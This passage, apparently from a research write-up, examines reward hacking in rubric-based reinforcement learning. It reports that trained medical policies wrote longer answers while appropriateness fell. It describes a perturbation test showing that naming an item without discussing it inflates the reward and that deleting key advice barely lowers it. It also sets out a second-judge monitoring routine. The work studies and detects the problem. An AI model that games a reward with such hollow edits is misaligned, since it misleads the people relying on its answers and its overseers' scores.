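Shorter answers barely helped, even though the trained policies had been writing four times as much as the untrained one. Changing how the reward combined the criteria recovered about a third of the loss. No version of the reward brought appropriateness back to its starting level, so the way the criteria are combined can't be the whole problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had earlier reported a similar reversal and attributed it to rubrics that leave out important kinds of failure.

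The exact figures are uncertain because language models rather than clinicians applied the physicians' criteria. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained medical policy, but one did so in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. The effect also varied by field, with appropriateness falling by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but rising by 16 in writing.

A benchmark could have detected the weakness before any training. The experiment measured how edits to the untrained policy's answers to 300 medical cases changed the weighted-sum reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Tests like these take few resources and show which changes a policy could learn to make to increase its reward.

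A second judge can reveal the same problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a routine that grades the policy every 20 steps on questions unlike those in training, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. The routine tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. It also tracks the training reward, to check that a proposed fix hasn't just slowed learning. The stronger judge can be wrong too, so a designer who uses its scores to validate a benchmark should have people check a sample, especially where the judges disagree.
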